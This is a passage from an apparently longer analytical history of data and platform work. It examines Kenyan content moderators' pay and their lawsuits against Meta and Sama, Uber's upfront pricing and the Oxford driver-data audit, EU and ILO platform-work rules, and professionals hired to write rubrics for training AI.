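| Two workers at Teleperformance, Nairobi | 30,000 and 36,000 shillings (about $230 and $280) a month | Kenyan average of $590 a month |
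| African data workers, nearly all in Kenya | 47 of 58 earned $500 a month or less | Kenyan average of $590 a month |
| Egyptian platform workers | $1.22 an hour on average | Egyptian average of $1.01 an hour |

The Sama salary comes from Africanews' *Kenyan Facebook moderators accuse Meta of not negotiating sincerely* (2023). For a 45-hour week, it is about $2.12 an hour, and the lower Teleperformance salary is less than $1.20. Both are below Kenya's average, but official averages usually cover only formal jobs, and most Kenyans work outside them for less. A moderator could therefore earn less than the average employee but more than most of their neighbours.

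Platform workers in Egypt earned less than the minimum wage per month but considerably more than it per hour, so the same earnings can support opposite conclusions. Raymond and colleagues report that workers made an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, less than half the minimum wage of about $147, but worked only about 12 hours a week. The average national wage of $195 a month and $1.01 an hour implies a working month of about 193 hours, which puts the minimum wage at about 76 cents an hour. Someone who could find 28 hours of platform work a week at the average rate would reach the monthly minimum wage.

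Workers may be unable to find that much work. Nearly half of respondents had made less than $30 in the previous month, while the roughly 4% who had made more than $300 raised the average. Three quarters said they depended on platforms to pay their bills. One worker said that earnings from UHRS stayed with an intermediary for 39 days before moving to PayPal, and didn't reach a bank card until the start of the next month.

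Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, defended its wages by arguing that paying substantially more would "distort local labor markets". A much better-paid labelling job could, for example, draw nurses or teachers away from work their country needs. This concern is real where an industry is large, but it seems weak for Sama, whose few thousand staff could hardly have distorted the labour market of a city with more than four million people. A more practical defence is that clients would go to a cheaper country if Sama paid more.

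The best evidence in the companies' favour is a randomised trial of Sama's training and hiring programme in Nairobi, which David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and Kiara Wahnschafft of MIT reported in 2021. People who received both training and a referral to a job at Sama later had better employment and earnings than a comparison group. This shows that such jobs can be better than the alternatives, at least for the people Sama set out to help. It does not address content moderation, where workers might earn more than before and still be worse off because of what they had to watch.

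Pay per task varies even more. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five platforms from her home in Colombia, earns between five and 25 cents a task. It also reports that Remotasks, a subsidiary of Scale AI, pays about one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI says that it matches or exceeds the minimum hourly wage wherever it operates. Both statements could be true only if such tasks are rare. A separate workforce of specialists with sought-after knowledge can earn $30 to $50 an hour from another Scale subsidiary.

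### Sama's work for OpenAI

Sama, a San Francisco company whose founder wanted to reduce poverty through digital work, became the best-known example of the industry's problems. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine that its staff in Nairobi had labelled text for OpenAI that described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter to detect such material in ChatGPT's output and in the training data for later models. This labelling was separate from the ranking of answers, though the two are often confused.

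The workers who read the passages took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, or 11 to 16% of the $12.50 hourly rate in OpenAI's contract with Sama. Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover offices, team leaders, quality checkers and staff benefits. That is partly reasonable, since Uber kept about a third of the fare without providing drivers with office space. But even a generous allowance for such costs leaves a wide gap between the contract rate and the workers' pay.

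Sama said staff could have individual and group counselling with trained therapists, but workers told Time that these sessions were rare and unhelpful. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health support. Sama ended its contract with OpenAI in February 2022, months early, and some labellers lost pay or their jobs as a result.

### The Facebook moderators' lawsuits

Sama's larger and longer job in Nairobi was moderating Facebook for much of sub-Saharan Africa. Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate, joined in 2019. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, his lawyers say Sama's advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants about disturbing content. Motaung developed post-traumatic stress disorder, severe depression and a relapse of epilepsy.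 Sama dismissed him after he tried to form a union, but says it did so because he bullied and coerced colleagues.

Motaung sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner, in May 2022. A second, larger case followed after Sama stopped moderating content in early 2023 and dismissed more than 180 people. *Kenya*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of that case, reports the moderators' claim that the dismissals were punishment for organising. They also allege that Meta told Majorel, the firm that took over the contract, not to hire anyone from Sama. Meta and Sama say the dismissals were ordinary redundancies.

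| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Motaung sues Sama and Meta |
| February 2023 | The labour court rules that Motaung can sue Meta in Kenya |
| March 2023 | 43 dismissed moderators sue Meta, Sama and Majorel, and others later join them |
| April 2023 | The court rules that it can hear their case too |
| October 2023 | Mediation between the moderators and the companies fails |
| September 2024 | The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's appeals in both cases |
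| February 2026 | The labour court postpones rulings in both cases |

The central question is whether Meta can be responsible for people it did not employ. Meta says that it "was not and has never been" Motaung's employer, and that it requires its partners to provide industry-leading pay, benefits and support. His lawyers argue that Sama acted as Meta's agent, because Sama's staff worked inside Facebook's own systems and in close contact with Facebook's employees, and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movement during working hours. If they are right, Meta managed the moderators through software while Sama signed their contracts. Uber's claim that it sold software to drivers raised much the same problem, although no outsourcing firm was involved.

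Evidence of harm goes well beyond Motaung. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* describes filings in which 185 moderators link these conditions to videos of terrorism, murder and child sexual abuse. In December 2024, the Guardian reported that Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of them. The moderators were seeking compensation, and some came from countries at war, so the diagnoses alone cannot show how much of the illness the job caused. Still, he diagnosed PTSD in at least three quarters of all 185 claimants. Selection seems unlikely to explain most of the PTSD among them, because they were also a large group compared with the office, which had more than 200 moderators according to court papers.

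Facebook had already agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to moderators in the United States for similar harm, according to MyJoyOnline's *Kenyan court due to hear case against Meta*. Reports differ on how much the Kenyan group wants. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* gives $1.6 billion, while the report on the filings gives 25.9 billion shillings, or about $200 million. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a separate suit seeking 120 million shillings per moderator, which is much closer to the lower figure when that is also divided per person.

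No court has yet decided whether the companies broke the law. The judge was due to rule on 12 February 2026 but adjourned both cases without setting a new date. The moderators said they might ask Kenya's chief justice to intervene (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Kenya court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta*). In November 2026, The Oversight Lab, a human-rights organisation, was still calling for compensation and for an investigation of the companies (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

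### A change in the law

Kenya's politicians meanwhile took up the question that the court had not answered. Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Inside Kenya’s Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, report that Sama took its legal troubles to President William Ruto. In December 2024, Ruto told company representatives that the government had changed the law and nobody could take them to court again. But the bill was still before parliament, and what parliament later passed did not match his description.

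The Italian edition of the investigation, *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, describes the amendments that parliament approved in August 2026. The amendments make outsourcing firms responsible for workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work, so Sama gains nothing from them, while Meta and other foreign clients in effect escape liability. James Oyange, a former TikTok moderator, said that the government had abandoned the workers and sided with big technology companies.

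Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, defended the bill in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). He argued that the old employment law assumed a physical workplace and a letter of appointment, and that redefining "employee" and "employer" would bring remote workers under the law and create jobs. That could help people who label pictures from home and have no recognised employer. According to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*, opponents of client liability also warn that foreign firms might take their business elsewhere.

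The threat is believable. In April 2026, Sama announced that it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi after Meta ended another large contract, which Sama had tried to keep (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). But the loss of the contract is also an argument for making clients liable, because an outsourcing firm that can lose so much of its business in one decision has little power to refuse a client's demands and may not have the money to pay a large award. *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) reports that gig workers' unions asked for changes to three clauses of the bill for this reason, and tech workers had already challenged it in the High Court in 2025.

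### Unions, and workers who study their own workplaces

In May 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT formed the African Content Moderators Union. Labellers in Nairobi later set up the Data Labelers Association, which had about 800 members by October 2025 and was drafting a code of conduct for platforms. Its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, described spending whole days outlining the wounds of dead people in crime-scene photographs.

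Office employees in Nairobi could organise more easily than Mechanical Turk workers because they met in the same building and had a constitutional right to unionise. Mechanical Turk workers had to find one another on forums, and in the United States they risked a price-fixing charge if they agreed on a minimum rate. But the Nairobi employees were also easier to get rid of as a group, because an employer can let short contracts expire.

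In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which Miceli leads, 19 data workers in countries including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany chose their own research questions and interviewed colleagues. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan wrote about drug dependency among moderators in Nairobi. Mophat Okinyi examined what happened when Remotasks shut thousands of African workers' accounts in March 2024, and Roukaya al-Hammada studied Syrian refugees who label data in Lebanon. An outsider might never have heard these accounts, since people who have signed confidentiality agreements are more likely to talk to a colleague. The project is a poor guide to how common each problem is, because the researchers chose problems they already knew to be bad.

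The union's survey has the same limitation. Its officers and Pidoux's team mapped 17 firms with operations across 43 African countries. They used company websites and workers' knowledge, since firms often change names or call themselves call centres. They then sent a questionnaire through the union's network. Of the 81 people who answered, 67 were unemployed and 48 had worked for Sama, so the results are strong evidence about a group of former Sama workers but weak evidence about data workers across Africa. Among the 63 who answered a question about difficulties, 56 cited low pay and 52 cited fear of reprisal.

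### The contracts

A further study by the same team, *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of memory and selection by using the companies' own documents. It relies on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European law that lets people demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Five former workers asked for their files, arguing that the law covered them because Sama has an office in the Netherlands and Teleperformance, which took over Majorel, has its headquarters in Paris.

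The requests for workers' records took from November 2024 to March 2025. Replies to Teleperformance's online form came from a no-reply address, and one link was broken. The company said it had deleted attendance records and performance reviews. Sama sent much more, though one worker's confidentiality agreement was missing its second page, which contained eight of the 17 clauses. Four of the five workers eventually received a contract or letter of appointment, and some had never had a copy before.

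The documents support several of the moderators' complaints. Teleperformance hired one moderator as a "Swahili customer representative" after telling them the job was translation. In one description of the work, Sama referred to resolving enquiries "empathetically" but did not use the words "content moderation" or mention traumatic material. One worker had year-long contracts, then a one-week contract, then a three-month one. Another received a performance rating of zero and a pay rise of 1,400 shillings, with no explanation of either.

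Sama's confidentiality agreement covered information about employees and the company's operations, and lasted five years after the job ended. Read literally, it could stop two former colleagues from comparing their hours. A Kenyan court might refuse to enforce it that strictly, but someone without a lawyer would have to risk breaking the agreement to find out.

Five workers are too few to show what most contracts say, and five of the study's seven authors belong to the union. Neither limitation casts much doubt on the wording of a contract the employer supplied. The method may be more useful to current employees than to former ones, because Teleperformance said it deletes many records 12 or 20 months after somebody leaves.

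### What had changed since Gray and Suri's fieldwork

Much of this resembled the experience of the crowdworkers Gray and Suri met. In Egypt, one respondent had started a Facebook group for UHRS workers and by then ran about 20. Another 120 respondents had paid or relied on unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money, much as Joseph in Kerala had used another man's bank account. Platforms still punished people without explanation, and one worker recalled a ban that followed a collective complaint about pay.

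Unpaid time in offices was overtime, rather than the time crowdworkers spent between tasks searching and refreshing the page. Sama's contract required staff to work extra time when necessary without extra pay. In the African survey, 11 of the 24 Sama workers with contracts for six to eight hours a day said they worked more than eight. A moderator on $414 a month who worked 54 hours a week instead of 45 would earn about $1.77 an hour instead of $2.12.

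LeadGenius had given crowdworkers team leaders who answered their questions. In Nairobi, a former manager told researchers that his job was to hold his team to 50 tasks a day, and a moderator described nine-hour days with five-minute breaks. Workers there had a manager between them and the software, but they could not necessarily ask for an exception, because the manager had a target too.

Gray and Suri worried that customers did not know there were people behind the services they used. Secrecy had since spread to workers, as some of the Nairobi moderators did not know what the job was when they accepted it and could not safely describe it afterwards. Disclosure to customers is therefore a weaker remedy unless workers are also free to speak.

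Employee status protected workers less than the debate about Uber might suggest. The Nairobi moderators already had the status that American drivers had gone to court to seek, along with salaries, written contracts and access to a labour court. Yet more than four years after Motaung sued, they were still waiting to learn whether the company that had set their work could be held responsible for it.

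## Pay set trip by trip, drivers' data and the law, 2021 to 2026

Uber was changing how it paid drivers while the Nairobi moderators waited for their rulings. It had originally charged passengers by the mile and the minute and kept a fixed percentage of the fare. At £1.50 a mile and 20p a minute, for example, an eight-mile trip that takes half an hour costs £18. If Uber's commission is 25%, the driver gets £13.50. If a surge raises the fare by half, to £27, the driver's pay also rises by half, to £20.25.

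Under upfront pricing, Uber sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, and shows each of them their fixed amount before the trip. The passenger might see £27 while the driver sees £15, so Uber keeps £12, or 44%. On another trip, Uber might charge £14 and still offer the driver £15, perhaps because no driver would take the trip for less.

Uber announced the system in London in February 2023 as "dynamic pricing" and seems to have extended it nationwide by that summer. Uber had also been replacing fixed rates with it in American cities, but Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, could find no public record of when or where.

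Upfront pricing let drivers see the pay before accepting a trip, which they had long wanted. Jason, the driver in Raleigh who might travel 15 minutes to take somebody half a mile, could have declined such a trip. But British drivers could no longer see what the passenger paid, which had appeared on their weekly statements, and Uber forbids them to ask. They also lost a shared interest with the company, because under a fixed commission a driver had earned more whenever Uber charged more.

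### Whether Uber pays drivers according to who they are

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, argues in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that this kind of pay-setting is more than ordinary pricing. She says companies use data on location, demand and workers' own behaviour to pay people different hourly amounts for similar work. The formulas keep changing, workers cannot see them, and the pay may be as little as the software calculates a person will accept. Dubal draws on legal analysis and research among drivers, for whom logging in had come to feel like gambling.

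Surge pricing had always meant that two drivers could earn different amounts for similar trips at different times. It is harder to establish whether pay also depends on the individual driver. The economist Kala (2025) uses Dubal's term only when people receive different pay for the same task because an algorithm has inferred their preferences. A platform doing this would pay each worker the least they would accept, much as a shop might charge each customer the most they would pay.

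Uber denies doing this and says it does not use a driver's acceptance rate, total earnings or earlier trips to calculate fares. The best-known evidence against the denial is an experiment by two brothers, reported by WFDD (2023), an American public radio station. They sat in the same room with their Uber apps open and saw nearly identical jobs, but the app offered one brother slightly more. This shows that pay could differ between drivers, but not why. Companies like Uber often test different prices on different users at random, and one brother may have been in a group that was offered higher pay.

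A convincing test would need a few hundred drivers. Half of them, chosen at random, would accept nearly every trip for a month, while the others declined the badly paid ones. Both groups would then wait in the same places at the same times and record their offers. If the app offered the first group less for the same trips, Dubal would be right about the most serious part of the claim.

The researchers would also have to compare which trips each group saw. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, told investors in February 2024 that the company was targeting trips to drivers according to their preferences and behaviour, "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". This could be harmless if it means sending long trips to people who like them. But suppose the software learns that one driver accepts trips worth £14 an hour and another refuses anything under £20. It could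 then send the £14 trips only to the first driver. Both drivers would see the same price for any given trip, as Uber says, but the first would still earn less because of what the software had learned.

Even if drivers could prove the practice, that might not help them in court. According to Fordham Law News, Dubal considers it legal in the United States unless it breaks minimum-wage or anti-discrimination law, and contractors generally have no minimum wage.

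### The Oxford audit

Drivers in Britain could at least find out what Uber had recorded about them, because data-protection law gives people the right to a copy of their records. Five African moderators used the same right to get their files. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used it on a much larger scale in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. The Oxford researchers spent two years working with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests data on behalf of gig workers. Through it, 258 drivers gave them records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data came as 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems, and the researchers had to match payments to trips by their times.

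They also held a session with 15 drivers to decide what to measure. One of the drivers' concerns was how to define an hour's work. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger and carrying them, while a British employment tribunal had counted all the time a driver was logged in and available. From 2020 to 2024, drivers made an average of £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and other costs.

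The two definitions also give different accounts of what happened after dynamic pricing:

| Average hourly pay before costs, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Counting only time driving to passengers and carrying them | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Hourly pay fell by 14% on the tribunal's definition of working time, which includes waiting, and by only 3% on Uber's, which doesn't. Dividing hourly pay on the tribunal's definition by hourly pay on Uber's implies that drivers spent about 60% of their logged-in time on paid work before the change and 53% after it. Most of the loss came from this extra waiting. Had the share stayed at 60%, pay per logged-in hour would have fallen by about 66p instead of £3.14.

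That makes it harder to blame the new pricing formula. Waiting times rise when drivers join faster than passengers do. Drivers at the session complained that this was happening, and one put the number of newcomers at 10,000. Dynamic pricing may have contributed by raising fares and putting passengers off, but a recruitment drive under the old system could have had much the same effect. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the causes.

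Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 made less per hour after the change and 21 made more. Those who made more tended to have slightly higher acceptance rates. This fits poorly with the idea that Uber pays drivers as little as they will accept, because drivers who accept more trips should then earn less. It would fit a system that rewards obedience, though the difference was small.

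The evidence that pay became less predictable is weaker than it looks. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on another's, where a score of 1 meant perfect predictions and 0 meant no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. They conclude that drivers could no longer rely on what they had learned about which trips paid well. But their table also shows that models trained on 2017 and on 2019 trips both scored 0.83 for 2024, almost as good as the 0.89 for a model trained on 2023 trips. The old patterns cannot have disappeared if seven-year-old trips still predict pay that well. The score for 2023 may have more to do with the models, or with changes in Uber's records, than with its pricing.

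The sample is also small and self-selected. Uber has about 100,000 drivers in the UK, and the 258 in the study had all signed up with an organisation that helps drivers challenge platforms. This is a bigger problem for the figures on average pay than for those on Uber's share of individual fares, which came from the company's own files.

### Why nobody agrees on Uber's share

Uber's take rate, its share of what the passenger pays, was fixed at 25% before the change. Afterwards, the average across trips was still 25%, but the median was 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The BBC reported shares as high as 47%. An Uber spokesman replied that shares were not that high when averaged over a week and that the take rate had been stable for many years, and the Oxford average supports him.

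But an average of percentages can stay nearly the same while the company keeps much more of the money. Suppose a driver receives £9 of a £10 fare and £22 of a £40 fare. Uber keeps 10% of the first fare and 45% of the second, an average of 27.5%. Its share of the combined £50 is £19, or 38%. Under the old commission it would have kept £12.50.

The Oxford records show this pattern, with Uber taking a larger percentage of more expensive trips. After paying the driver, Uber had an average of £8.47 left for each hour a driver spent on trips between January 2020 and February 2022, and £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Binns and colleagues treat the rise as extra money taken from drivers' work. They mention adjusting hourly pay for inflation, but not this figure. British prices rose by more than a fifth between the midpoints of the two periods, so inflation could account for more than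 half of the increase.

They also report that drivers earned less per minute on trips where Uber's share was largest, but this does not show that higher fares leave drivers worse off, as they infer. Uber's share is largest when the fare is high and the driver's pay is low, so trips selected for a large share will include many badly paid ones, even if expensive trips paid drivers as well as cheap ones did. The sounder conclusion is that drivers no longer get a fixed share of the fare on expensive trips.

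Discounts cause further disagreement about Uber's share. Suppose a trip normally costs £20, the passenger has a £4 discount, and the driver receives £14. Uber's share of the full price is £6, or 30%, but it collected only £16 and so kept £2. In the weekly figures it has recently begun giving drivers, Uber subtracts discounts and outside fees from its share. The Oxford study uses the full price, on the grounds that Uber chose to offer the discount. That method is better for comparing a driver's pay with the price Uber set for the trip, though Uber's is better for finding out what the company made.

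In the American figures, the take rate depends on whether tips are counted. *FairFare* collected records of 76,625 rides from 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024, a period that covers both pricing systems. Customers paid an average of $24.71, of which drivers received $13.60 in base pay and $2.82 in tips, while $7.44 went to fees, a take rate of 30%. The $24.71 appears to include the tip, though, and excluding it raises the rate to 34%.

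### What other investigators found

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) relies more on interviews, with 95 American platform workers between 2021 and 2023. It covers Uber, Lyft and five delivery and shopping companies. Human Rights Watch says six of the seven used algorithms with opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay, so workers did not know what a job would pay until they had finished it, or how the company had calculated the amount. The companies usually answer that they offer flexibility. Uber's own records support this on hours, but flexible hours do not make pay easier to understand.

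Human Rights Watch also surveyed platform workers in Texas. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), who work for the organisation, report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that nearly a third had lost access to an account through an automated decision at least once, and that companies later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing. An error rate near one half would be alarming, but the true rate could be lower, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, or higher, because some of the workers who weren't cleared may never have appealed.

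Human Rights Watch's *ILO Labor Treaty Should Protect All Gig Workers* (May 2026) announced a further report on gig work around the world. Drivers in about a dozen countries said they had accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing might lower their ratings. Rosenblat and Stark had found something similar in American forums ten years earlier. A survey of about 1,000 workers in Paris and Bordeaux found pay of less than €4 an hour after expenses, which is about a third of the minimum wage and lower than anything in the Oxford records. Most delivery platforms in France treat their workers as self-employed.

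### Employment status in California and Britain

O'Connor v. Uber, the case in which Judge Edward Chen said that Uber sold rides, never settled whether drivers were employees. An appeals court ruled in 2018 that drivers who had agreed to private arbitration could not sue as a group. Uber paid $20 million to end the case in 2019, and its drivers remained contractors.

California's legislature passed a law that made it much harder to classify workers as contractors. Uber, Lyft and the delivery companies responded with Proposition 22, a ballot measure that voters approved in November 2020 and the state's highest court upheld in 2024. It keeps app-based drivers as contractors as long as the company does not set their hours or make access to the app depend on accepting any particular request. That condition rules out acceptance targets like those Rosenblat and Stark described, although companies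 can still reward drivers who accept more requests. The measure also gives drivers who lose their accounts a right of appeal.

Proposition 22 sets minimum pay at 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a trip and finishing it. Where the minimum wage is $16, the guarantee is $19.20 for each hour of that time. A driver who spends 60% of their logged-in time on trips is guaranteed only $11.52 per logged-in hour, plus an allowance per mile. The company can use any formula to set pay above the minimum, so Dubal regards the measure as having legalized algorithmic wage discrimination.

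The UK Supreme Court looked more closely at how the app worked when it ruled in February 2021 that Uber drivers were "workers", a British status between employee and contractor that brings a minimum wage and paid holiday. The judges noted that Uber set the fares, wrote the contract, hid destinations from drivers until they had picked up the passenger, penalised them for declining too many trips, and used ratings to decide who could stay on the app. They also considered what Uber could do to drivers who did not follow its advice, which the company had described as suggestions.

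The ruling also counted drivers as working whenever they were logged in and available in their area. According to Binns and colleagues, Uber complied only in part, because it still pays only for time spent driving to passengers and carrying them. At the 2024 minimum wage of £11.44 an hour, a driver who spends 53% of logged-in time that way is guaranteed only about £6 per logged-in hour. Average pay before costs was well above this, so the low guarantee matters mainly to drivers who have a bad week or high expenses.

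One driver at the Oxford session said it cost Uber nothing to have every driver on the road at once. Paying for waiting time would change that, but Uber might then limit how many people could log in. At least one driver there wanted some planning, with Uber telling people which hours were worth working.

### Automated dismissal

Data-protection law gave European drivers another way to challenge Uber, whatever their employment status. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Drivers who had lost their accounts over suspected fraud used it to sue Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court found their role little more than symbolic.

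In related rulings on the same day, the court ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers more of their data and to explain how automated systems affected their work and pay. The court did not let the companies withhold all of this as trade secrets. A real explanation is a considerable gain for drivers used to standard replies from support staff, but it does not change their pay, and they may still have to accept the formula once they understand it.

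The Dutch data regulator went much further in August 2026 and fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud without any human involvement, and also suspended drivers and permanently closed accounts over low ratings.

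Uber disputes the last point and says it never automated permanent decisions. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber told Reuters that temporary suspensions were usually brief, that drivers could contest them, and that it would appeal against a fine it considered disproportionate. Uber also said only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

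That number, 126, is surprisingly small given how much drivers on the forums worried about ratings, and it is a reason to doubt that dismissal over ratings was common in Europe by then. But it covers a single year and leaves out temporary suspensions, which can cost someone a week's income. The threat of dismissal can also change how thousands of drivers work, even if platforms don't often carry it out.

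### Disclosure and unions in American states

American states have focused on giving drivers more information and letting them bargain. A Colorado law passed in 2024 requires platforms to show drivers a ride's fare, distance and direction before they accept it. The campaign for the law used figures from *FairFare*. Showing the direction instead of the address is a sensible response to Uber's concern about discrimination by neighbourhood, because drivers learn enough to judge the trip but less about who lives at the destination.

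In November 2024, Massachusetts voters approved a law that lets ride-hailing drivers form unions and bargain with the companies while remaining contractors. California passed a similar law in 2025, as part of a deal that also reduced the insurance Uber and Lyft had to carry. Public officials supervise the bargaining in both states, and their oversight is meant to protect drivers from price-fixing charges.

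A union could negotiate over things that disclosure doesn't change, such as the pay formula or how the company handles a disputed suspension. It would probably struggle to maintain its membership, because so many drivers soon leave that organisers would have to keep recruiting new ones.

### The European directive

European courts had been deciding such questions one company at a time. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for Glovo were employees, and Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines. Also in 2020, a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's software had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even because of illness or a strike.

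The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is supposed to make such lawsuits less necessary. If a platform controls somebody's work, the law will presume that the person is an employee, and the company will have to prove otherwise. Drivers in O'Connor v. Uber spent years trying to establish that they were employees. But each country decides under its own law which facts count as control, so the presumption may be much easier to use in some countries than in others.

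Other parts of the directive also apply to self-employed workers. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, have a human make decisions to suspend or dismiss them, and consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. Platforms must also provide a private channel where workers can talk to one another, which Mechanical Turk never had. The directive bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, according to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026).

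These rules cover most of the controls that Rosenblat and Stark described, except pay. Platforms will have to explain more about how their software works, but the directive sets no minimum rate and does not stop them from setting the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately. The effect of the rule on human decisions will depend on how seriously companies take it, since Uber had claimed human review in Amsterdam too.

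Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, that only four had done so in time. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three on 1 December, not including Lithuania.

| Position at the deadline | Countries |
|---|---|
| Had put the directive into national law | Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Slovakia |
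| Had met parts of it | Bulgaria, Czechia, Sweden |
| Already had laws giving platform workers employment status | Cyprus, Malta |
| Still drafting, after a minister said it would be late | France |
| Had published no draft | Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark |

Countries that miss such deadlines can be fined, but the process is slow. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in carrying out a directive on whistleblowers. Unions also worry about what the late countries will pass, and warn that some plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

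### The international convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Bot Populi, the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against the treaty, and fourteen governments abstained, including those of India, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Australia.

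The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) is broader than the European directive but weaker. It covers platform workers whatever their employment status, though a country can exclude limited categories. Platforms must tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. A worker can ask for a written explanation of a decision that seriously harms their access to work, and for a review if they lose pay or an account. The convention requires "appropriate human involvement" but does not require a human to make the decision.

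The ILO's 2026 convention on platform work is weakest on pay. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage, without counting tips, but governments need only consider doing the same for the self-employed. Valerio De Stefano, a labour lawyer who advised the workers' side during the negotiations, is more hopeful. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026), he stresses that a company's contract cannot settle whether somebody is self-employed if the facts of the work show otherwise. The UK Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about Uber.

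The convention will come into force a year after two countries ratify it, so it cannot bind any country before mid-2027, and it will bind only those that ratify it. India's abstention is a bad sign for the crowdworkers Gray and Suri met there.

### Crowdworkers and data workers

The directive and the convention both cover online work as well as driving and delivery. The directive applies to work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based. A person in Spain who labels images for an American platform could rely on it, but Ayesha, who checks drivers' photographs in Hyderabad, could not.

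The convention could cover people like Ayesha if their countries ratified it. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026) lists data work among the jobs the convention addresses. De Stefano says it excludes sites that only carry job advertisements, but Mechanical Turk also filtered workers by approval rate and handled their pay. He also thinks the right to withdraw from dangerous work should allow online workers to stop looking at harmful content without a penalty. Even a written explanation when an account is closed would be an improvement for crowdworkers.

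It is less clear whether the convention covers employees of outsourcing firms. It applies where a digital platform uses automated systems to organise the work, and an office with supervisors and shifts may not qualify. It also recognises intermediaries, firms that supply workers to a platform, which should help people who reach a system such as Microsoft's UHRS through an outside company. The moderators suing Meta in Nairobi would have to argue that Meta acted as a platform and Sama as its intermediary. Even then, the convention requires governments to divide responsibility between the two but does not specify how, and Kenya's parliament has already chosen to place it on the outsourcing firm.

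## Professionals and app workers paid to train AI, 2024 to 2026

By the time the ILO adopted its convention, the people training AI included American lawyers, doctors and screenwriters as well as office workers in Nairobi. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that some were paid $100 an hour or more, which is more than a week's pay for a Facebook moderator at Sama.

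AI developers wanted professionals because chatbots trained on contractors' rankings had become better at sounding right than at being right. Dzieza (2026) writes in *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, that the industry began to worry about a plateau around the start of 2025. Programming was an exception because a computer can run code and check whether it works, so a model can try many solutions and learn from the ones that pass. A legal memo cannot be checked this way, so developers started paying lawyers to write down what a good memo contains, and paid people in dozens of other occupations to do the same for their own work.

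### How a rubric works

The result is a rubric, a list of things a good answer must contain, with points for each. Take an invented example. A landlord asks a chatbot whether she can keep $900 of a tenant's deposit to repaint a living room. The paint has faded, the tenant lived there for four years, and the lease allows deductions only for damage beyond ordinary wear. A lawyer might write this rubric:

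| Content of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Faded paint after four years is probably ordinary wear | 4 |
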